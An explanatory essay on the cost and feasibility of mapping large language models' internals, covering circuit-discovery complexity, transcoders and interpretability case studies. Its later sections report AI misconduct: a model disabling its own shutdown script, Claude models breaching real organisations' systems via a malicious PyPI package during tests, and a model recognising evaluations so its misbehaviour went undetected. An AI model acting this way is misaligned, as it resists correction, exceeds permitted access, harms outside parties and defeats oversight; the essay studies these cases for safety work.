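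At eight A100 hours per 1,000 features, analysing all 5 million features of the Gemma 2 9B transcoder would take 40,000 A100 hours, ten times the number of H100 hours needed to train the transcoder. The A100 is slower than the H100, but less than ten times slower. Analysing features only when they appear in a map takes much less time, since a map with 55 features would need less than half an hour.

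### Handing the work to AI agents

By late 2026, AI models were doing much of the labelling. McDougall and colleagues used no human raters to score the features in *Gemma Scope 2*. A model read passages that activated a feature and others that didn't, and wrote an explanation of the feature. It then received the explanation with a shuffled list of passages and had to pick out the ones that activated the feature.

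Agents can also run experiments, as they did for Tigges and colleagues before describing each neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski had Claude Haiku select, from the neurons a search had found, those related to apology or distress. They also made 50,000 to 80,000 calls to Claude as a judge in their evaluations. At one cent per call, these would cost $500 to $800, while a person spending one minute on each judgement would need at least 830 hours.

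Grouping units into a readable diagram has been harder to automate. Probe prompting, a method from 2025, tests how each feature responds to short sentences about a concept, such as "Texas" or "capital", and groups features that respond alike. A person still approves the list of concepts. In the original graphs for five short prompts, an average of 70% of the influence on the output passed through features, and the rest involved error terms. In the simplified graphs, the average share passing through features was 54%, because features that the method left out counted as errors. The method produced no valid groups when the test sentences were in English and the prompt was in French.

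Automated labelling introduces errors, especially when the same model writes and judges the labels, and even small error rates add up across a map. If each label has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a map with 23 labelled neurons, like the one Arora and colleagues made for the Dallas question, has about a 69% chance of containing at least one wrong label. Some wrong labels would be harmless, but one on a central neuron could change the whole explanation.

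People therefore still have to review at least some of the maps. If agents drafted the maps and a person spent ten minutes reviewing each, 1,000 maps would take 167 hours of human work instead of 3,000. Whether ten minutes is enough depends on how easily the reviewer can spot a plausible but wrong label. Intervening on the model is usually a better way to find one than looking at the diagram again.

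### Checking the map

Most interventions take little computing time once someone has decided what to test. Altering each of 55 features at five strengths on 100 prompts takes 27,500 forward passes, or about nine minutes of H100 time on the imagined large model. Finding prompts on which the map and a rival explanation predict different answers takes longer.

Some of the most informative checks take much more computing because they repeat the preparation. For a map made of cross-layer features, repeating the analysis on an untrained copy of the model means training another transcoder, which would take another 3,844 H100 hours for Gemma 2 9B. Checking whether the features depend on the random starting point means training one more. McDougall and colleagues save other researchers some of this computing by releasing some of their autoencoders and transcoders in versions trained from different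 starting points.

Comparing a model's map with that of an untrained copy also takes less work when the maps use neurons, because the copy already has them. An analyst would still have to repeat the search and the interventions, but would not have to train a new set of units.

### Paying during training instead

A developer could also build a model that is easier to map. In an ordinary transformer, nearly every weight is non-zero, so each neuron has thousands of inputs that might matter. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero. Barez and colleagues explain that training begins with all the weights available and gradually reduces how many may be non-zero. In the sparsest models, less than 1% of the weights are non-zero.

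The OpenAI researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of a set of simple tasks. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in ordinary models that predict text about equally well. When the researchers removed a circuit's units and left the rest of the network intact, performance on the task fell sharply. This is good evidence that the circuits matter to the model, since the remaining parts could not easily take over.

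According to Barez and colleagues, weight-sparse training requires substantially more computation than ordinary training, and the models are hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters. By comparison, GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has about 124 million parameters. Making a sparse model larger can improve its ability without making its circuits harder to read, but training it then takes even more computation.

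Whether the extra training is worthwhile depends on how many maps people need. If reading time shrank in proportion to the circuit, three hours would become about 11 minutes. At $50 an hour, this would save about $140 per map, so an extra $1 million spent on training would pay for itself after roughly 7,000 maps. The actual saving is probably smaller, since a person still has to work out what each remaining part does.

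The OpenAI researchers also tried to explain an existing dense model by training a sparse one alongside it. They added "bridges", linear maps that translate between the two models' activations, and trained the system so that a run could switch between sparse and dense layers and still predict text well. The developer could then keep using the dense model, which is more efficient. But the sparse model would be a substitute, like a transcoder, and would need the same tests.

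### When the model changes

A transcoder needs to be trained only once if the model stays the same, but developers often release several versions of a model, and further training can change what the model's activations mean. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues took the autoencoders and transcoders they had trained on the original versions and continued training them on conversations. This was faster than starting again and made the features easier to compare.

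An alternative is to learn only what changed between two versions of a model. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* estimates that the simplest form of this takes 1.5 × 10¹⁹ operations for a pair of 7-billion-parameter models, and that the full method takes about three times as many. At the efficiency assumed earlier, that is roughly 8 H100 hours for the simplest form and 25 for the full method.

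Labels and maps also need rechecking after a model is updated, even when the units are neurons, because a neuron may keep its place in the network but take on a different role. Rerunning saved interventions takes little work and can identify the maps that no longer hold, so people can spend their time on those.

The computing and human work per output depends most on how many outputs a map covers. All the work on a map of one answer goes into explaining that answer, whereas a map of a general behaviour may cover thousands. If a general map takes 12 hours of human work and holds for 10,000 outputs, that is about four seconds per output, plus the time needed to check that each new output falls within the map's range.

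## Whether finding the map is intractable in principle

Searches such as ACDC and edge pruning return a circuit without guaranteeing that it is the smallest one that works. Testing every subset of a network's neurons would give that guarantee, but even a network of 300 neurons has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ subsets, far too many to test. Some problems with exponentially many candidates are still easy to solve. For example, simple methods can find the cheapest way to connect a set of towns by road without trying every option. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that most of the questions they studied about finding circuits have no such shortcut unless some widely believed conjectures are false.

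### What makes a problem hard

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n². A step count of 2ⁿ doubles with each added item and soon becomes unmanageable.

CLIQUE, a standard hard problem, is to decide whether a party has a group of k guests who all know one another, given a list of the guests and who knows whom. A proposed group is quick to check, and problems whose answers are quick to check form the class NP. CLIQUE is also NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every problem in NP. Problems that are both NP-hard and in NP are called NP-complete. P is the class of problems that can be solved in polynomial time, so if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, CLIQUE cannot be solved in polynomial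 time. To prove that a new problem is NP-hard, researchers find a reduction, which is a quick method for turning any case of a known NP-hard problem into a case of the new one.

When the best answer is too hard to compute, a nearly best one may be enough. Some NP-hard problems have an approximation scheme, which means that for any margin the user chooses, such as 1%, a polynomial-time method gets within that margin of the best answer. For other NP-hard problems, such a scheme can exist only if P = NP.

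A hard problem can also be manageable when one part of it is small. Suppose the host wants to send home at most 20 guests so that no two of those who stay know each other. One member of every acquainted pair has to leave, so a method can pick a pair, try sending each member home, and repeat with the pairs that remain. Because at most 20 guests can be sent home, it explores at most 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, however long the guest list is. Such a problem is fixed-parameter tractable, which means that it can be solved in time f(k) · nᶜ, where n is the size of the input, k is the parameter (here, the limit of 20) and c is a constant. The function f may grow very quickly, but it depends only on k.

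The obvious method for CLIQUE checks every group of k guests. With 1,000 guests and k = 20, there are about 3 × 10⁴¹ groups, and doubling the guest list multiplies that number by more than a million. Problems at least as hard as CLIQUE in this respect are called W[1]-hard. FPT ≠ W[1] is the conjecture that they are not fixed-parameter tractable.

### Which questions about circuits are hard

Adolfi and colleagues studied multilayer perceptrons, the MLPs found in every layer of a transformer, with single neurons as the units and outputs of 0 or 1. A circuit is sufficient if it gives the same output as the whole network when all neurons outside it are removed. The researchers considered circuits that must do this on one given input and circuits that must do it on all possible inputs. In the table, "hard" means no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP.

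| What the method has to find | On one input | On all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| The smallest sufficient circuit | Hard | Harder still |
| The smallest set of neurons whose removal changes the output | Hard | Hard |
| The smallest set of neurons that carries one input's output into runs on other inputs when patched | Hard | Hard |
| The smallest set that shares a neuron with every sufficient circuit | Hard | Hard |
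| Whether removing up to k neurons from a given set can change the output | Hard, but manageable for a small set | Hard |
| A sufficient circuit with at least one neuron known to be indispensable to it | Tractable | Open |
| Neurons that are active on every example in one group and on none in another | Tractable | Open |

For each of the four smallest-set problems, Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out both an approximation scheme and any polynomial-time method that always comes within a fixed number of neurons of the best answer. Counting the rival sufficient circuits in a network is also computationally hard.

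Requiring a match on all inputs makes the problem harder because even checking a proposed circuit requires searching for an input on which it fails. The researchers suggest that this partly explains why circuits that look faithful on test data can fail elsewhere. The smallest-circuit problem for one input is NP-complete, so it can be translated efficiently into SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. SAT is also NP-complete, but SAT solvers often work well in practice.

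The tractable questions are useful but limited. One is how to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which is a sufficient circuit with one indispensable neuron. One way to find one is to put the neurons in any order and remove them one at a time until the output changes. The circuit just before the last removal is quasi-minimal, because removing that neuron changes the output. Repeatedly halving the list instead takes only about 22 runs for a network of 3.8 million neurons, but the resulting circuit may still contain nearly all of them.

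The test for whether removals can change the output is practical for small sets. For example, the three name movers and eight backup heads in GPT-2 small have 2,048 subsets, so a researcher could try removing each one on a given prompt.

Explanations that refer only to a model's inputs can also be hard to find. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares multilayer perceptrons with simpler models by how hard it is to answer questions about which inputs explain a decision. In 2021, Wäldchen and colleagues showed that it is hard to find a small set of inputs that determines a classifier's decision with a given probability. Adolfi and colleagues tightened these results by proving that the smallest set of inputs that fixes the decision, whatever the other inputs are, is hard to find even in a network with one hidden layer.

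### Turning party guests into neurons

A reduction from CLIQUE shows why the problem is hard. Suppose there are five guests, A to E, and the pairs who know each other are AB, AC, BC, CD and DE. The question is whether three guests all know one another.

The recipe builds a network of 12 neurons: one input, one neuron for each guest, one for each acquainted pair, and one output. An input of 1 activates all the guest neurons. Each pair neuron adds the activations of its two guests and subtracts 1, so it is active only if both guests are. The output neuron adds the activations of the pair neurons, subtracts 2, and outputs 1 if the result is above zero. The output is therefore 1 only if at least three pairs are active, and the full network has five.

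A sufficient circuit must keep the input, the output, at least three pairs and the guests in those pairs. Three pairs involve at least three guests, and they involve exactly three only if those guests all know one another. So a sufficient circuit of eight neurons exists if and only if three guests all know one another, as A, B and C do here. Keeping BC, CD and DE would also give the right output, but that circuit has nine neurons because those pairs involve four guests.

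The same construction works for any guest list and any k, with a target size of k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 neurons. A fast method for finding the smallest circuit would therefore also solve CLIQUE quickly.

Keeping networks shallow doesn't help, because the recipe always produces a network with four layers, one input, one output and connections of strength 1, however long the guest list is. Asking for a small circuit doesn't make the problem fixed-parameter tractable either, because the target size depends only on k. Limiting the total number of neurons in the network does, but only because a method could then try every subset of neurons.

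### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted another conjecture about hard problems, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). ETH concerned 3-SAT, a version of SAT in which each condition involves three variables. It stated that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest formulas with n variables. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, give the exponent of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly n log log n / √log n, which grows slightly more slowly than n. An internal Claude model found the refutation in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Neither algorithm is close to polynomial time, and P versus NP remains open.

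Adolfi and colleagues did not rely on ETH.

| Result | Assumption |
|---|---|
| The smallest sufficient circuit is hard to find | P ≠ NP |
| It has no approximation scheme | P ≠ NP |
| It stays hard when depth, weights and circuit size are small | FPT ≠ W[1] |
| No fast method is right in all but a few cases, or with high probability | Several further conjectures about complexity classes |

The results about small parameters assume that FPT ≠ W[1], which ETH implies. The refutation of ETH removes one reason to believe this conjecture, but it could still be true. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* still treats it as a plausible assumption and recovers many of the old ETH-based results from it. Researchers had also asked whether FPT ≠ W[1] implies ETH. If somebody proved this now, FPT would have to equal W[1], since ETH is false. The results about small parameters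 would then lose their basis, but the NP-hardness results would stand.

P ≠ NP rules out only a polynomial-time search for the smallest circuit. The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) gives a stronger limit. Adolfi and colleagues have a second reduction, from the problem of sending guests home, in which the number of neurons N grows only in proportion to the numbers of guests and acquainted pairs. If ETH holds, finding the smallest circuit therefore takes exponential time in N in the worst case.

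*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which the new algorithms do not contradict. Applied to the same reduction, this hypothesis implies that no method always finishes within 2^(N^(1−ε)) steps, for any ε above zero, which is only slightly weaker than the old bound.

The new algorithms don't make circuits easier to find in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every formula a computer could store. Fortnow and Gasarch predict in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will beat conflict-driven clause learning, a standard method in practical SAT solvers.

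The refutation could reasonably lower confidence in other conjectures supported mainly by decades of failed attempts to disprove them. P ≠ NP also has other support. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!*, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) give more weight to the fact that a polynomial-time method for SAT would yield one for every problem in NP than to the failed attempts.

### From the theorems to large language models

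To conclude from these theorems that nobody can map large models, one needs an argument like this:

1. Explaining a behaviour requires finding the smallest circuit that produces it.
2. No efficient method finds the smallest circuit in every network.
3. Large trained models are among the networks on which efficient methods fail.
4. A somewhat larger or slightly unfaithful circuit would be just as hard to find, or would not explain the behaviour.
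5. Therefore, nobody can map large models.

The only proven claim is that no efficient method works on every network, and the proof assumes P ≠ NP. The result is relevant to transformers because they contain MLPs, at least when the map's units are neurons.

The theorems do not show that trained models are hard cases, because the networks in the proofs encode puzzles and nobody knows whether training produces anything similar. They also describe how the work grows with network size, so they set no minimum number of steps for any particular model. In SAT itself, typical cases can be far easier than the worst ones.

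Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easier to find. Redundancy could help, since a search has more chances to find a sufficient circuit when there are many, but those circuits would be competing explanations. The researchers think the evidence so far is against such a structure, because existing searches often return circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary. This evidence is weak, because the search methods may be at fault. For example, edge pruning did much better than ACDC on the names task.

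An explanation doesn't always need the smallest circuit either. The XOR example from Hadad and colleagues showed that the smaller of two circuits isn't necessarily the mechanism. Even in the networks built from CLIQUE, a simple search that removes one neuron at a time until no more can be removed can get reasonably close to the smallest circuit. In the party example, it could stop at nine neurons instead of eight. For k = 20, it would stop with at most 572 neurons, compared with 212 for the smallest circuit if the group exists. In any network built this way, the circuit it finds is less than three times the size of the smallest one.

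Other networks could be much worse for this method. The lack of an approximation scheme means that no fast method can get arbitrarily close to the smallest size, but one might still guarantee a result at most twice that size. For the smallest set of inputs that fixes a decision, Adolfi and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a result within any constant factor of the smallest size unless FPT = W[1].

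Approximate faithfulness is less well understood. The theorems require the circuit's output to equal the network's, whereas researchers usually accept a circuit that preserves most of a logit difference. Adolfi and colleagues leave approximate outputs to future work. Loosening a requirement sometimes makes a hard problem easy. For example, linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of limits, is NP-hard if the quantities have to be whole numbers but tractable if they can be fractions. Other problems stay hard even when fractions are allowed.

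Approximate faithfulness can also be hard to achieve, at least in the worst case. Suppose the party network outputs the number of active pairs, and a circuit may keep only k guests but should preserve as much of that number as possible. Finding the best circuit then means finding the k guests with the most pairs of acquaintances among them, a problem called densest k-subgraph. Manurangsi showed that this problem is hard even to approximate, assuming ETH, and Brunner and colleagues derive the bound from the Satisfiability Hypothesis instead.

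### What the researchers conclude, and what heuristics achieve

The same researchers were blunter in an earlier paper, *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (2024), which describes basic questions about circuits as infeasible to answer, even approximately. In 2025 they wrote that their results "should not paralyze efforts to interpret neural network models". They recommend looking for parameters that stay small in real networks and for easier questions whose answers are still useful.

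They also offer an explanation for ACDC's mixed record. ACDC runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general. But its method of removing one part at a time suits the search for quasi-minimal circuits, which can reproduce a behaviour and still contain many unnecessary parts.

The strongest evidence against pessimism is that heuristics, methods that often work but have no guarantees, have found useful circuits, as ACDC did on the task about dates. But success on small, well-studied cases does not show how well heuristics work elsewhere. For most behaviours of a large model, the size of the smallest circuit is unknown, so nobody can tell how close a heuristic's circuit is to that size.

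Faithfulness is easier to check than size, because running a circuit on a given input takes one pass. Guaranteeing faithfulness on every input is much harder, and even the certified circuits for small image classifiers cover only limited regions of inputs. Explaining how a model produced a particular answer often doesn't require that guarantee, but proving that the model will never behave in a certain way does.

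## Whether large opaque models can be mapped in practice

A map that no theorem forbids may still take too long to draw, or be too big for anyone to understand once it is drawn. A sceptic about large models can therefore leave complexity theory aside and argue as follows:

1. Explaining an output causally means tracing what caused it.
2. For a large model, the full trace is too big to build or to grasp.
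3. A partial trace is not good enough.
4. So, in practice, nobody can explain causally what large models do.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) make a similar argument against mechanistic interpretability, the research programme that tries to explain networks through their internal parts. They point out that an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If such a short description captured what the model does, developers could probably have built a much simpler model. Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that a summary has to leave out the rare cases that fit no simple rule, and these are often where the risks lie.

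The first premise is true if "tracing" means finding what made a difference to the output, but false if it means following every step. Someone who changes the postcode on a loan application and gets the same decision has learned something causal about the model without following any step inside it.

The second premise is true of a whole model, but the comparison between terabytes and a paragraph confuses summarising a model with explaining one of its answers. An explanation of one answer doesn't have to cover everything the model can do, just as a paragraph can explain how a clerk found one number in a telephone directory without summarising the directory. The point about rare cases counts against general maps more than maps of single outputs, since a map of one strange output is a map of a rare case. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise.

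### Large models that researchers have mapped

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) studied Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. The paper extended distributed alignment search so that gradient descent also learned settings that researchers had previously found by trial and error. On a simple numerical problem, Alpaca's activations matched a causal model with two true-or-false variables, which might record, for example, whether one number is larger than another. The match held when the researchers changed the inputs and the instructions. This was good evidence about one small task, but somebody had to propose the causal model first.

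Two months later, in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) published a study of how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions with options A to D. The full-size model chose the right letter 68% of the time. A version with 7 billion parameters did so 26% of the time, about the same as guessing, but reached 32% when the researchers scored it on the text of the answers instead of the letters. Knowing an answer and naming its letter are therefore partly separate skills, and the researchers studied only the second.

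Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and an MLP, which makes 5,200 components. The researchers calculated how much each component adds directly to the scores of the output tokens:

Δ = W_U f(p) / RMS

Here f(p) is what the component adds to the residual stream on prompt p, W_U is the unembedding matrix, and RMS is the factor by which the model rescales the stream before unembedding. Subtracting the average over the four letters leaves how much the component promotes one letter relative to the others. One forward pass gives this value for every component.

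Averaged over 128 prompts, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the positive contributions to the right letter. The researchers then patched in these components' activations from a prompt with a different right answer, which recovered almost all of the model's performance on that other prompt. Some of the heads attended from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right option and copied it to the output. They seemed to identify that letter by its place in the list, such as "third item".

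However, when Lieberum and colleagues replaced A to D with random letters, an answer's position in the list explained only part of what these heads did. The two components with the largest direct contributions also had much smaller total effects, and the researchers could not satisfactorily explain why. They chose not to study how the model finds the right answer, which was the biggest omission. Kamath and colleagues encountered the same gap two years later in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

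The 2025 maps by Lindsey and colleagues showed more of the steps from a short prompt through intermediate concepts to the answer, but only for a minority of the prompts they tried. In 2026, researchers at Goodfire described individual neurons in a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, and Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. These descriptions can serve as variables in a causal map, but they don't show how a model this large reaches a particular answer.

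Researchers have built useful traces in large commercial models, but this record includes no complete one. Even for choosing a letter in a four-option multiple-choice question, the published maps leave out how the model determines which answer is correct.

### Size, length and complexity

The number of parameters has proved to be the most manageable obstacle, though people often treat it as the main one. Attribution patching takes no more passes in a large model than in a small one, and a leading developer can afford the training that learned features require. Size can even help, since the smaller versions of Chinchilla could not choose the right letter in multiple-choice questions and so had no working mechanism to map. Cammarata retrained an image model at sizes that differed by a factor of up to 300 and found its neurons readable at every size.

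Long outputs are harder to explain because an attribution graph covers only one token. In one of the 2026 incidents that Anthropic investigated, a model wrote about 50,000 tokens while working out whether the internet it had reached was real. At three hours per graph, reading one for every token would take 150,000 hours, or about 75 years of full-time work.

However, a long text also records intermediate steps. With the weights fixed, the model's next token depends only on the text so far and random sampling. A researcher can therefore stop a transcript at any point, change a sentence, and let the model continue. Modern models write out much of their reasoning in a chain of thought before they answer or act, so a researcher can treat each written step as a variable without mapping the calculation behind it.

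The shortcut works only for reasoning that the model writes down. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less informative to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Complex behaviour is a separate obstacle, and it can occur even when the answer is short. Choosing a letter has one right output and an obvious measure of success. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* reported in 2025 that researchers have also found models using different procedures for variations of the same task, in ways that seem arbitrary.

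Work by AI agents is both long and complex. An agent may take hundreds of actions, each of which depends on earlier ones and on replies from other computers. A question such as whether the agent acted recklessly concerns a pattern across many steps, so there is no single token at which to start a graph. A replay also has to simulate the other computers, and the simulation may be inaccurate.

### What researchers expect

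Hendrycks and Hiscott support their argument with a list of methods that seemed promising and then disappointed. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a model, but a 2020 paper found that they barely changed when researchers set whole layers of the model to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern vanished when researchers tried a different dataset. Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite Chinchilla, where months of intensive work produced only a partial explanation. Their list does not include the maps of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had published two months earlier.

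They recommend working from the top down, as meteorologists do when they study weather systems instead of molecules. Their preferred method, representation engineering, finds patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them. But a pattern across many neurons can be a variable in a causal map, and suppressing it is an intervention. Their objection therefore applies to maps made of small parts and does not rule out coarser ones.

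Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed direction for similar reasons. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) says that near-complete reverse-engineering still feels "far out of reach", though it doesn't rule it out. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. They could make these rebuild a model's activations more accurately, but didn't know what the improvement was good for. They also predicted that classifiers built from sparse features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this mostly proved false. The team now picks problems with a measurable result and tries the simplest methods first. It still values partial understanding, which it credits with the field's practical successes.

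Some researchers think this gives up too much. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if every method has to beat simple baselines, researchers will keep the methods that pass that test, whether or not they produce understanding. That is a risk for basic research, but it matters less to someone who needs to know why a particular model behaved as it did.

Anthropic's team, which produced the best-known attribution graphs, has also changed its priorities. According to Lindsey, the team's main aim used to be a full understanding of how networks work, but over the past year it has turned towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey says this is because Claude and other models have done unwanted things that somebody has to explain, and because reading models' outputs may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Since the team had these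 practical reasons to change, the change is weak evidence that its original aim was impossible.

Cammarata, at Goodfire, has become more hopeful about mapping large models. If neurons are readable as they are, AI agents can run large numbers of experiments on the network itself. The design changes that made Cammarata's image model easier to read were meant only to help deep networks learn, so progress in AI need not make mapping harder. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replies that outsiders can't tell whether these results apply to leading companies' models, because the designs are not public, but expects at least some of the results to apply.

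None of these groups has a complete map of a large language model, and only Goodfire's researchers seem to expect to get near one. The sceptic's conclusion still depends on whether a partial map is good enough, which varies with what people use it for.

### Finding a bug

Nanda and colleagues describe an investigation that began because Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes prevented its own shutdown by disabling a script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The model was solving maths problems in a computer terminal, and the researchers had told it that asking for the next problem would trigger the shutdown.

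Nanda and colleagues first read the model's chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. They then changed the prompt to give the shutdown absolute priority, and the model always complied. Their map has one arrow, from the clarity of the instructions to the model's action. They stopped there because it answered their question.

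Other bugs require access to the model's activations. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell to 48.1% when the questions had a harmful framing. The researchers had only a partial map of how the model answered such questions, but they largely restored its accuracy by adjusting a single feature linked to refusal.

A map is good enough for fixing a bug if it identifies a change that removes the fault, keeps working on new cases and doesn't break anything else. It can leave out nearly all of the model, but if the fault has a second cause that the map omits, the fault may return when the prompt changes.

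### Investigating an incident

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 had to obtain a hidden piece of text from a fictional company. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a real security company's database. The model had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation in its chain of thought.

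Anthropic at first accepted this as the likely explanation. If it was right, stronger evidence that the systems were real should have stopped the model. In September, Anthropic tested this prediction by cutting the transcript just before key decisions, editing what the model had seen, and having the model continue from there many times.

| Change to the transcript | What happened in the replays |
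|---|---|
| Signs that the system was real, added before the decision to upload | The model noted that it might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but still acted outside the test environment in about 45%, much as before |
| A line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet | The model never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it |
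| A reminder of which systems were in scope, placed last | The model stopped in 90% of replays |
| The same reminder, placed three turns earlier | The model stopped in 40% of replays |

The first row counts against the original explanation, because the model's stated view changed a great deal but its actions hardly changed. The second row still supports an arrow from evidence of reality to action, but only the most explicit evidence made a clear difference. The reminders suggest another cause. An instruction had less effect the more the model had done since reading it, and Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth.

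To isolate the effect of context, Anthropic took the replies that the model had received from other computers and showed them, one at a time, to fresh copies of Claude Mythos 5. The copies classed 79% of the replies as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real following only about 1% of its actions. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but read it differently in the middle of the task.

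In another incident, an internal research model stopped its attack after noticing a real company's name. When Anthropic replayed the transcript from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays, and in none when a fictitious name replaced the real one. It stopped every time when Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real. So the name made a difference, but the model would usually have carried on.

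Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5 with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns a model's activations into a written description. For 44 of the 234 actions where the model had described its surroundings as simulated, the tool's descriptions suggested that the model's surroundings were real. The tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence that the model's statements did not fully match its internal state.

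Anthropic's researchers trust the chain of thought and the model's answers to follow-up questions most, because they have the most experience with these two kinds of evidence. For causal questions, there is a good case for giving the edited replays more weight, because they are interventions and the model's answers were easy to sway. When the model was told that its reply was private, 27% of its answers acknowledged possible harm, compared with 13% otherwise. The replays are imperfect too, because another Claude model simulated the outside computers in the longer ones, and each replay began from a transcript in which the model might already have misbehaved.

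Anthropic looked for a single root cause but could not identify one, and did not find what in training had produced the behaviour. Even so, a map with a handful of variables, nearly all of them pieces of text, was enough to correct a mistaken first account of the incident and show what would have prevented it.

### Reading concepts without tracing every step

Investigators often want to know which concepts a model uses but does not write down. An attribution graph can show this for one token, but reading the graph takes hours. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, introduced a faster tool called the Jacobian lens. It turns the residual stream at any layer into a list of words the model is disposed to use, immediately or later.

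The lens relies on a matrix for each layer l:

J(l) = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t

Here h_l,t is the residual stream at layer l and token t, and h_final,t′ is the stream after the last layer at the same token or a later one. The fraction records how much each number in the final stream changes when a number in the earlier stream changes slightly. The researchers average it over tokens and over 1,000 ordinary prompts. To read an activation h, they multiply it by J(l) and apply the model's own last step:

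lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J(l) h))

Here norm rescales the result, and softmax turns the scores from W_U into probabilities.

Averaging over prompts distinguishes directions that raise a word's score in general from those that raise it on only one prompt. Suppose one direction in the stream raises the score for "Texas" by 2 on one prompt out of 1,000 and has no effect on the rest, while another raises it by 0.5 on all of them. Their average effects are 0.002 and 0.5, so the lens links the second direction to "Texas" much more strongly than the first.

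When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", it only counted to five. Partway through the count, the lens listed "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer, along with "thoughts" and "consciousness".

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes a language model's computation as a causal graph whose nodes are concepts. The lens lists some of the active nodes but not the causal links between them. It uses average effects, so a word it lists may not have influenced a particular answer. To find out, the researchers have to intervene, for example by removing the word's direction from the model's residual stream. They did this in safety tests where words such as "fake" and "fictional" showed that the model had recognised a test. Removing those directions could make the model behave harmfully when it otherwise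 had not.

The lens needs no second model, and each reading takes little more than one extra matrix multiplication. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an outside engineer's analysis, found that running the lens while a model writes adds almost no overhead if it covers only a small set of words. The lens is therefore practical for long transcripts, where building a graph for every token is infeasible.

The lens can list only concepts that correspond to a single token, though, and in roughly the first third of the layers its output is mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, traced some of the errors to tokens with very noisy gradients, which distort the average. Their version sorts activations into clusters, fits a matrix to each, and gives little weight to clusters that produce poor readings. In their tests, it found the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning more reliably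 than the original.

### Assuring safety

A safety guarantee requires more of a map than any other use does, because it covers inputs that nobody has tried. The sceptic's third premise is largely right here, because a partial map can reveal one danger while the unmapped part of the model may contain another.

On Anthropic's existing tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. Researchers suspected that the model was recognising the tests, so they subtracted the direction in its activations that represented being tested. The rate rose to about 8%, as Nanda and colleagues recount. Subtracting one direction was enough to show that the first result was misleading, but the true rate may not be 8%, because the subtraction only partly solved the problem.

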